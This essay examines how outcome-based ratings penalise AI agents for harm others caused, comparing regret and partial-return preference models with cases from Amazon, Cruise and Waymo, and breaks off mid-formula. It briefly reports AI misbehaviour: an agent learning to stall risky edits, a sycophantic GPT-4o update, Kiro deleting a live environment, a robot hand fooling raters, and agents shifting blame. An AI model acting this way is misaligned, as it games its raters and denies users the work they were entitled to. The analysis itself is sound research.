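# Ratings that punish an AI for harm caused by others: blame, credit assignment and what agents learn from it

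## How an AI agent comes to be punished for what someone else did

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It edits files, runs commands, books travel, or hands part of a job to another program. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on people's judgments of their work, and those people tend to look at how the work turned out. It can turn out badly because the user typed the wrong date, a payment service was down, or a colleague broke something at the same time. The agent then gets a low rating for harm that somebody else caused, and if the rating is used in training, later versions of the agent will act slightly differently.

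In this setting, punishing an agent only means giving it a low score that makes the behaviour before the score less likely in future. It doesn't imply that the agent suffers or deserves anything. The important questions are which behaviour becomes less likely and whether anyone would have wanted that.

### From a rating to a change in behaviour

Ratings mostly take one of two forms. A scalar score rates a single piece of behaviour, for example with a thumb up or down, or one to five stars. A pairwise choice records which of two pieces of behaviour the rater prefers. People can also give feedback through corrections, demonstrations and comments, among other ways, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback. It is still the usual form for tuning language models.

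The standard way to train an agent on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. Developers first collect samples of the system's behaviour and ask people to judge them. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score behaviour so that its scores match the human judgments as closely as possible. Finally, the system produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely, often with an extra term that limits how far the system moves from its starting point.

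For pairwise choices, the second step needs an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *RENEW* (2026) writes in this form:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^0)}{\exp R(\sigma^0) + \exp R(\sigma^1)}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers one stretch of behaviour, σ⁰, to another, σ¹. R is the score that the reward model gives to each stretch. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if they are equal and about 88% if the score for σ⁰ is 2 higher.

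The formula has a term for each stretch of behaviour but no term for why it ended well or badly. If raters regularly prefer runs that ended without an outage, R falls for runs that ended in one and for whatever tended to come before the outage in the record. Reinforcement learning then spreads the penalty further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF tunes a response as a whole, whereas the earlier stage of instruction tuning works on one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. For an agent, the "response" may be two hours of work and several hundred actions, and in the simplest version of the method, one low score at the end counts against all of them. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions produced a reward or a penalty. When other parties contributed to the outcome, the task includes working out whose actions they were.

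Blame is harder to assign correctly when the rater sees only part of the situation. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human ratings of flat images. Instead, it learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because they could not tell this apart from reaching the object in a flat image. An outage can lead to the opposite error, in which a user blames the agent for harm it did not cause, because the user sees the broken site but not the colleague's edit that broke it.

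Reward no longer comes only from human judgment. Alongside RLHF, Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from something a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This is also a result rating, a score based on how things turned out, so an agent can lose reward because the test server is down.

Companies also draw rewards from ordinary use. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) used purchases as the reward and found that training on them clearly improved the agent's recommendations, which is good evidence that agents can learn something useful from crude results. But an agent can also miss that reward because the customer's bank declined the card. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down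 ratings as a reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and it suspects that the new signal contributed. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That seems right, but the rating doesn't show who caused the problem.

The time between an agent's action and its rating is likely to grow. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turned users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and released a new version as often as every five hours. Most of that feedback arrived within an hour of an edit. On longer tasks, they expect the user to be "evaluating a complete outcome rather than a single edit in isolation", and they welcome this as a clearer signal. It may well show more clearly whether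 the job got done, but a longer job also gives other people and programs more time to affect the outcome before anyone rates it.

### The same judgments as evaluation scores

Developers use these ratings to compare agents as well as to train them. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Each time the agent finished a stretch of work, the user saw a prompt to "rate the agent's performance" with one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, so the researchers trained a model to estimate the missing ratings from features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed its code at the end. They then compared versions of the agent by average satisfaction.

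Users are invited to rate the agent's performance, but a user whose site is broken may have little else to judge by. In a comparison like this one, much of the harm from outside should affect both versions about equally often, adding noise without favoring either. But if one version takes on more of the work in which other people's mistakes can do damage, it will get lower ratings, and a developer who chooses by ratings will drop it.

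User reactions also reflect things that have little to do with the behaviour being rated. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of tuning chat models on live traffic, reports that models trained on such reactions gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest response. Partly for this reason, the team used these models to provide an extra score for ranking candidate responses rather than directly as a reward.

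### Who else can cause the harm

Here, a third party is anyone or anything, other than the rated agent, whose action affects the outcome. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes the user who gives the rating.

- The user: someone gives a booking agent the wrong date and arrives at a hotel that has no room for them.
- Another agent: a research agent passes a wrong figure to a writing agent, and the finished report misleads its reader.
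- A tool, a service or a source of information: Amazon put one disruption to its retail site down to an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.
- A bystander: a person with no part in the task edits a shared spreadsheet while the agent is halfway through a calculation.
- An attacker: someone plants instructions in a web page, and the agent reads the page and follows them.

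Real cases tend to mix these. At Amazon, someone let the wiki go stale, the agent relied on it, and an engineer acted on the agent's advice, but a bad rating would penalize only the agent. Outcomes are even harder to trace when several agents are involved. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) observes that outcomes then come from the interaction among the agents, and that delays between action and feedback obscure which actions caused which outcomes.

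### The fix and the outage

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to put corrected code into live use on a website. The fix is worth +10. With probability *q*, a colleague of the user makes a configuration error that takes the site down, and the outage is worth −30. The values add, so the total is −20 if both happen and 0 if neither does. When the agent chooses what to do, it cannot tell whether the error will occur, though it may have some idea how large *q* is. The user later sees the outage and rates the agent.

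In variant A, the outage would have happened whether or not the agent shipped. The colleague has, say, switched off the wrong server.

In variant B, the colleague enters a bad setting that has no effect until the next code release loads it. The agent's fix is that release, so the colleague's error does harm only because the agent shipped the fix.

To the user the two can look identical. The agent shipped, the site went down, and one star seems about right.

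### Cause, fault and what to do next time

That one star runs together three questions which can have three different answers.

The usual test of causation is counterfactual. An agent's action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, with everything outside the agent's influence left as it was. In variant A, the outage would have happened anyway, so shipping made no difference to it. In variant B, the outage needed both shipping and the bad setting, so both were causes.

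Someone is at fault if they fell short of what they ought to have done, given their role and what they could know. In both variants, the colleague can be the only one at fault, since the agent competently did what the user asked.

What the agent should do next time depends on how likely the error is, how much harm it would do, and what else the agent could do, not on who was at fault last time. In variant A, the agent should ship again, because holding back would have lost the fix without preventing any harm. In variant B, the agent should check the configuration first or wait if bad settings are common enough or if checking takes ten seconds, even though the colleague was wholly to blame for the outage.

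*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had participants judge an AI system and its user separately on causality, blame, how far each could have foreseen the outcome, and whether the outcome would have occurred without them. A star rating combines all of these judgments into one number.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking in the United States, has officially drawn a version of this distinction for years. It reviews crashes in which, for example, another motorist ran into a truck. The agency's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2024) counts a crash as preventable if a driver with normal judgment and foresight could have foreseen that it might happen and avoided it by steps that were within the driver's control and would not have risked another kind of mishap. The agency stresses that such a finding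 does not establish fault, negligence or legal liability.

The condition about other mishaps matters for agents too, because an agent that holds back a fix leaves the original bug in place. Employers can be stricter. The University of Maryland's *Preventable Accident Guidelines* class collisions at intersections as preventable even when the university's driver broke no traffic rule, as well as practically all accidents while reversing. This is sensible as advice to be careful, but it works less well as a scoring rule because the surest way to score well is never to reverse.

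Software engineers have a custom of reviewing outages without assigning fault. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the blameless postmortem, a written review that records an outage's contributing causes and the steps to prevent a repeat. Reviewers assume that everyone did the right thing with the information they had. They avoid blame because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems.

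An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 shows how easily the three questions are confused. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate its working environment. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", had caused the outage, not AI. It also introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, these safeguards fit poorly with the claim of user error.

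The label "user error" assigns fault, and peer review is meant to prevent a repeat. Neither settles whether Kiro's action was a cause, and by the Financial Times' account it was. The case is close to variant B because the excess permissions did harm only once an agent used them.

### Three answers and four questions of fact

A developer could handle the user's one-star rating in several ways. One is to rate the agent's decision, giving it a good mark if the choice was good given what the agent could know at the time, whatever happened afterwards. Another is to rate the result, whoever caused it, and rely on many repetitions to teach the agent which choices tend to end badly. A third is to divide the result among its causes and penalize the agent only for its own share.

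The choice among them depends largely on four factual questions. One is whether people do blame an AI for harm that others caused. If they seldom do, ordinary ratings need little correction. Another is whether instructions, or a fuller record of who did what, change how raters judge. Much of the case for rating decisions depends on the answer, because this method requires raters to disregard an outcome they already know.

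It also matters whether misplaced blame teaches agents to decline, defer or do less when acting would have served the user better. A badly built reward can teach this. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it faced no penalty for code it had not written. If misplaced blame does not have the same effect, the case for rating results is much stronger. Finally, it matters whether any person or machine can reliably identify what made a task fail, because without that a developer has no sound basis for dividing the penalty.

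## The case for rating the decision instead of the result

Training can change what an agent chooses, but not what a colleague types into a configuration file or whether a payment service stays up. People who favor rating decisions therefore think a rating is useful if it gives the learning algorithm information about whether the agent chose well, and that any part of it that reflects somebody else's behaviour is at best noise. On this view, an agent that ships a fix competently should get full marks even if it runs into an outage it could not foresee, while an agent that ships recklessly should not get full marks even if no harm follows.

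The most developed version of this argument concerns preference models, which are assumptions about how a person's reward function (what they value, and how much) produces their choices. Bradley–Terry is one example. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that nearly all recent work on RLHF had used a flawed preference model, which can favor bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

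### Two models of what a preference means

The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a stretch of behaviour, or segment, is the sum of the rewards collected in it, luck included. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula again, with total reward as the score:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r_t^{\sigma_1} - \sum_t r_t^{\sigma_2}\Big)$$

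Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any difference x into a probability.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far the actions in a segment fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

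The state s is the situation at a given step, and a is the action the agent took. V\*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The difference, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), is the reward the agent loses on average by taking a instead of the best action. It is zero if a is the best action and positive otherwise.

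Both V\* and Q\* are averages over everything that might happen next, so they don't depend on what actually happened. A colleague's error affects the agent's regret only through how likely the error was. Some papers use the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is the negative of a single step's regret.

These definitions assume that the agent can see the whole state. For an agent working in a company, s has to mean what the agent could know when it chose. Otherwise, if a colleague had already entered a bad setting where the agent couldn't see it, the formula would penalize the agent for not knowing about it.

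### A lottery ticket and an outage

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the regret is 1 whether or not the ticket wins. The partial return from buying a winning ticket is +998. A rater who judges by partial return will prefer a lucky buyer to someone who sensibly kept the money.

Take away the chance and much of this disagreement disappears. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible consequence, the values of the intermediate situations cancel out and regret becomes

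$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

If two segments start in the same situation and both run to the end of the task, the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. Only the difference in partial return is left, so the two models give identical probabilities. They can still differ on segments that stop midway. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because its segment ends before the crash.

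The website example shows what another party's action does. Take variant B, where the colleague's bad setting does harm only if the agent ships, and suppose the agent can only ship or hold back. Shipping is worth 10 − 30*q* on average and holding back is worth 0, so shipping is the better choice if the chance of an error, *q*, is below one in three. If *q* is 0 or 1, nothing is left to chance and partial return and regret agree. In between, they come apart:

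| Chance of the error | What happened | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Shipped, no error | +10 | 0 | +3 |
| 10% | Shipped, outage | −20 | 0 | −27 |
| 10% | Held back | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| 50% | Shipped, no error | +10 | 5 | +10 |
| 50% | Shipped, outage | −20 | 5 | −20 |
| 50% | Held back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can still be rated down for its decision when somebody else was at fault. When *q* is 50%, the agent should hold back, and shipping has a regret of 5 even if nothing breaks. The rating also depends on what else the agent could have done. If the agent could check the configuration and get any error corrected before shipping, and this reduced its payoff by 1, its expected payoff would be 9. Shipping unchecked would then be a mistake whenever *q* was above one in thirty.

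In variant A, where the agent's choice doesn't affect whether an outage happens, shipping has no regret at any *q* and holding back has a regret of 10. Partial return gives the same ranking if the rater compares runs that both had an outage or both had none. During an outage, for example, shipping scores −20 and holding back scores −30. Comparing a run that had an outage with one that didn't can reverse the ranking, because an agent that ships during an outage scores −20 while one that holds back when there is no outage scores 0.

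The last column of the table shows the change in expected return, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate model. It is the reward collected, plus the value of the final situation, minus the value of the starting one. It accounts for where the agent began and ended up, but does not remove the effect of luck. Averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, it equals regret with the sign reversed. At 10%, the +3 and the −27, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero, but a single unlucky run still scores −27.

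A formal argument also supports regret. Knox and colleagues prove that if people's preferences followed regret, an unlimited number of those preferences would always be enough to identify the best behaviour. Partial return offers no such guarantee. In one of their counterexamples, a safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so nobody could tell from their choices, however many there were, whether the risk was worth taking.

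That proof assumes that raters never make errors. If they instead choose according to the logistic formula, they will pick the win over the safe option slightly more often when the win is worth 11, and an algorithm could learn from the difference. But this works only if human error has exactly the mathematical form that the algorithm assumes, and Knox and colleagues call relying on it "an undesirable crutch". I find that persuasive for star ratings from busy users, whose errors are unlikely to fit the formula.

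### What people preferred in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a simple game to study how people judge. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, one cell at a time. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score, while hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. Each move subtracts 1, or 2 on brick. Coins add a little and roadblocks subtract a little. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them the rules by letting them play, with rewards expressed in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each up to three moves long. The researchers dropped participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

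Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip and check which predicted people's choices better. On cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, a coin toss scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means the regret model typically gave about a 56% probability to the choice a person made, against 54% for partial return. Neither model predicts a single choice well, but regret improved on the coin toss's loss by about 1.6 times as much as partial return did.

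The researchers then learned reward functions from these preferences under each model, found the best behaviour for each learned function, and scored that behaviour with the true rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also added a second batch of clips chosen to improve the partial return model's results, because the first batch alone had led it to driving worse than random moves.

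The human data don't test how people treat luck, because they came from a deterministic task in which the van always went where the player steered it. The results show that people look beyond the rewards in a clip to the positions where the van started and ended. They can't show whether people would excuse a van that took the right road and met a sheep by chance, which is the question that matters most when third parties cause the harm. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, regret and change in expected return are the same in such a task. The score of 0.57 therefore supports equally well a model in which raters blame the agent for every unlucky outage.

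When the researchers estimated the weight of each component of regret from the preferences, the value of the starting position got only about half the weight that regret requires. Damage done before the agent arrives lowers that starting value. If a colleague has already broken the build, a rating based on regret would excuse the agent for all of the resulting loss, while raters like these would excuse it for about half. A grid game is weak evidence about software teams, but this error would penalize agents for problems that others caused.

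### Mistaking a verdict for a reward

If people do judge by regret, developers who assume partial return have been misinterpreting their judgments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences of that mistake.

Training a reward model means finding a number for each step so that the sums of these numbers explain people's preferences. The number will approximate the reward if raters add up rewards, or the optimal advantage, A\*, if they judge decisions. In the second case, a developer who assumes that raters add up rewards (partial return) will use A\* as a reward and train the agent to maximize its total.

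If the estimate is perfect, this does no harm. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so the agent maximizes its total by always choosing the best action. It may even learn faster, because the immediate reward already contains the information it needs to act well.

Real estimates have errors, and these can add up. If the estimates for the best actions around some loop total slightly more than zero, the agent can repeat the loop forever, collecting reward and never finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in 1,080 simulated runs. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and whether the best loop's total was positive or negative correctly predicted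 which would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Language models are a special case because developers usually treat each reply as a separate choice and train the model to maximize the score of that reply alone. Knox and colleagues show that the same training method is correct if the score is an advantage, since the best reply is the one with the highest advantage. This is one possible explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does. It also means that ordinary RLHF may already rate decisions, but only if the raters judge decisions rather than results, whatever the developer calls the score.

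### Learning from regret directly

If preferences are already verdicts on decisions, a developer can do without the reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a standard variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that variant, the optimal advantage of an action equals α log π\*(a|s), where π\*(a|s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the regret model gives

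$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big)$$

The preferred segment is σ⁺, the rejected one is σ⁻, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Training adjusts the agent's policy, π, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. Hejna and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy when given unlimited preferences generated by regret. Direct preference optimization, a method for tuning language models without a separate reward model, is the special case in which each segment is a single step from the same starting point.

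The method was tested on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. Given numerical descriptions of the scene, it did better on five of the six than a method that first learns a reward function. Given images, it ran 1.6 times as fast as that method with less than a quarter of the parameters, although the two performed about equally well when comparisons were sparse. The preferences came from a highly trained program that estimated regret, so by design they fitted the method's assumption that preferences reflect regret.

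The method had mixed results with human preferences. Across four sets of simulated walking and hopping data, it was clearly best on one and roughly tied for best on another, but fell far behind on a third. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the third set followed preplanned rules instead of judging by regret. If so, the method's performance depends on whether raters judge by regret, as it assumes they do.

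### What a rater has to know

Regret compares what the agent did with the best it could have done, so a rater needs some idea of the best option. Knox and colleagues accept that regret will predict people's choices less well where raters lack expertise. But they designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was usually hard to work out, and regret still predicted people's choices better. Comparing two actions from the same situation is also easier than rating one, because V\* cancels and the rater only has to say which action was better.

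A customer who gives a coding agent a star rating may be using it because they can't write code. They would have trouble judging what a good engineer would have done, or how often colleagues enter bad settings. This is a good reason to get decision ratings from experienced reviewers instead of customers.

Raters can also go wrong by expecting too much of the agent. Q\* assumes that the agent will act as well as possible after the action being rated. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. But if raters prefer that road for this reason and the trained car drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

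Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the rater believes the agent will follow. They also prove a limit on how much a rater's beliefs can hurt the trained agent, in a simplified setting with consistent raters and single-step comparisons. The ideal belief is the one that would produce the best agent obtainable from those comparisons. If a rater's estimate of an action's value differs by δ from the estimate under that belief, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, or 100δ when γ is 0.99.

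One simulation placed agents that sometimes moved at random in a small grid with cliffs. When agents moved at random half the time, simulated raters who allowed for this produced better results than raters who assumed the agents had perfect control, with average returns of −7.4 versus −8.5. But when agents moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced better results than raters who assumed the true rate.

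Real raters respond to what they believe about an agent. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of 46 people a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another group of 46 a video of it crashing into obstacles. Both groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes favored caution more than the other group did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

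A rater who wrongly thinks a coding agent can undo a bad release within seconds will approve of shipping when the risk is high enough that the agent ought to wait. One remedy is to tell raters about the agent's known limits and show them its recent behaviour as training goes on. Raters still rate the agent's decisions, but they judge them against what it can realistically do.

### Judging a decision after seeing the result

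The hardest objection to answer is that a rater who has seen the outage will find it hard to ignore. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly because it happened to turn out badly. The regret model excludes this bias because it is built on the assumption that people prefer the better decision even when the worse one had the better outcome. Knox and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded, and later experiments have tried to get raters to judge by regret.

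A developer could also hide the result from the reviewer, who would see the record up to the moment of shipping and say whether the agent should ship. This is possible with a hired reviewer but not with the user whose site went down, who already knows the result. Hiding the result also discards evidence, because an outage may show that errors are more common than anyone had thought.

Another possibility is to accept that raters respond to outcomes and model them accordingly. Knox and colleagues observe that the deterministic formula for regret, which amounts to change in expected return, seems to suit raters who judge by what they saw happen. An algorithm could use this formula to infer how much people dislike outages and value fixes, then calculate whether shipping is worth the risk. That calculation would require the probability of the colleague's error, which is much harder to establish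 in an office than in a grid game. People's choices would also have to reveal how strongly they preferred one outcome to another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgment. An agent can learn from preferences based on partial return that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from preferences based on regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the coding agent, users could report how much harm the outage caused them, while engineers judge whether shipping was sensible given the information the agent had.

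## The case for rating the result, whoever caused it

To rate an agent's decision, someone has to work out what the agent should have done. People who favor rating results doubt that anyone can do this reliably across thousands of tasks. An outage or a crash is easier to record than a bad decision, and it hurts the user just as much when someone else is to blame. On this view, careful and careless agents will both have bad luck, but over many tasks the careless ones will have bad results more often.

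### Crashes that were somebody else's fault

Koopman makes a similar argument about self-driving taxis in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*. He disagrees with some industry supporters, who want to count only the crashes a robotaxi caused. They ask why a company's reputation should suffer for other people's mistakes, and they expect far fewer crashes once every car on the road is one that never causes any.

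Koopman replies by imagining a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect, so human drivers keep running into the back of it. The driver behind is at fault every time, but if the robotaxi is in twice as many crashes as a human driver would be, its passengers are in more danger. A score based on fault gives the robotaxi's designers little reason to change the braking. It also gives no credit to a car that avoids crashes other people would have caused.

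Koopman also warns that machine learning may get better at avoiding blame without reducing harm. A coding agent scored on fault could learn to ask the user to approve every release. Outages would then look like the user's mistake but happen just as often.

Somebody also has to decide who was at fault. After a robotaxi crash, the company that runs the robotaxi often decides, and it holds the sensor data and has good reason to blame others. Koopman describes two robotaxis that each hit the same towed vehicle. The company blamed the way the towed vehicle was positioned, but later issued a recall to fix the problem. Another robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car, and its operator said the other driver was most at fault. The operator may be right, but turning was still a bad decision.

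### The Cruise crash

The best-documented example is a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, involving a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports on the crash with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms, and Smith (2024) notes that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel.

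The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, ran over her and stopped. It started moving again almost immediately to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

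The police concluded that the Nissan's driver, who fled, was most at fault, and they also cited the pedestrian. Without the Nissan, the robotaxi would not have hit her. A measure that counted only crashes that the robotaxi mainly caused would probably have left this one out.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent estimated that a person would need two to three seconds to react to such a surprise at night and more than a second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, about when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her about 2.1 seconds before that point, and the robotaxi's camera had captured that collision. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision,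 which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, finds an earlier mistake. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

The dragging was more clearly avoidable. Exponent found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision, and its normal response to a side collision was to pull over. An error in its map also kept it from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

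This case is awkward for decision ratings, which judge a choice by what the agent could know. A reviewer who relied on the software's assessment might approve of pulling over, since that might be sensible after a minor side collision, but a reviewer who relied on the sensor data might not, because one camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. A result rating would penalize the dragging either way. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary from the federal road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

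Cruise's leaders were slow to focus on the dragging because they were preoccupied with the Nissan. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi alone, which gave them a real grievance. One executive wanted to open meetings with regulators with a clip that would "establish clear fault of human driver". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but its written report to NHTSA that afternoon didn't mention the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

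The case supports result ratings only up to a point. Cruise's false report shows that a company can hide results as well as misjudge fault, so somebody independent has to record them. Koopman mainly argues against excusing an agent because somebody else was at fault, and a good decision rating wouldn't excuse it for that reason either. He found the robotaxi's mistakes by going through its decisions second by second. From the injury alone, he could have learned that something was wrong, but not what to change.

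### Crash counts and insurance claims

Waymo, another robotaxi company, has published safety measures based on fault and others that count crashes whoever caused them. Liability insurance claims depend on who is legally responsible. The insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those expected of human drivers. According to results quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had two bodily injury claims against an expected 26 (92% fewer) and nine property damage claims against an expected 78 (88% fewer). Waymo (2024) described the study as a complement to its crash data, which include crashes regardless of fault.

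The latest of those crash data, from Waymo, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Over the same distance in the same areas, human drivers would have had far more crashes:

| Crashes, regardless of fault | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 48% |

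By either measure, Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers. They had 8% of the injury claims expected for human drivers and, when fault is ignored, 18% of the expected crashes involving any injury. The two figures cover different periods and use different benchmarks, so fault may explain only part of the gap.

Waymo had fewer front-to-rear collisions than human drivers would have had, so it does not resemble the robotaxi in Koopman's thought experiment, which doubles the crash rate by braking too hard. But the improvement was smaller than for any other type of injury crash with a reported percentage. Front-to-rear collisions made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The driver behind is usually liable, so liability claims against Waymo would tend to leave out collisions in which someone ran into a Waymo car.

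Crash counts also provide more evidence. Two injury claims are very few to draw conclusions from, and both were still open when Waymo published the study. The crash data include about 180 injury crashes, which could be counted without waiting for a court ruling. Outside researchers can count crashes too. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities, though Waymo's rate was higher in Austin.

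These comparisons are informative because the human drivers face similar streets and careless motorists. A coding agent that works on badly run websites will have more outages than one that works on well-run sites, even if it makes better decisions. Its developer should compare it with other agents, or with people, doing similar work on similar sites.

Koopman would keep both measures. If crashes blamed on robotaxis fell while total crashes didn't, robotaxis could be shifting blame to other drivers instead of preventing harm. But he wants any measure of fault to rest on objective methods and transparent review, and says no routine system for this exists yet.

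### What a result reveals about a decision nobody saw

Economists have a more general argument for taking results into account. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considers whether a worker's pay should depend on output when the employer can see output but not effort, and luck also affects output.

Holmström shows that it should, if the worker dislikes effort and the employer can't observe it. For an employer who doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies

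$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x,y))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,y;a)}{f(x,y;a)}$$

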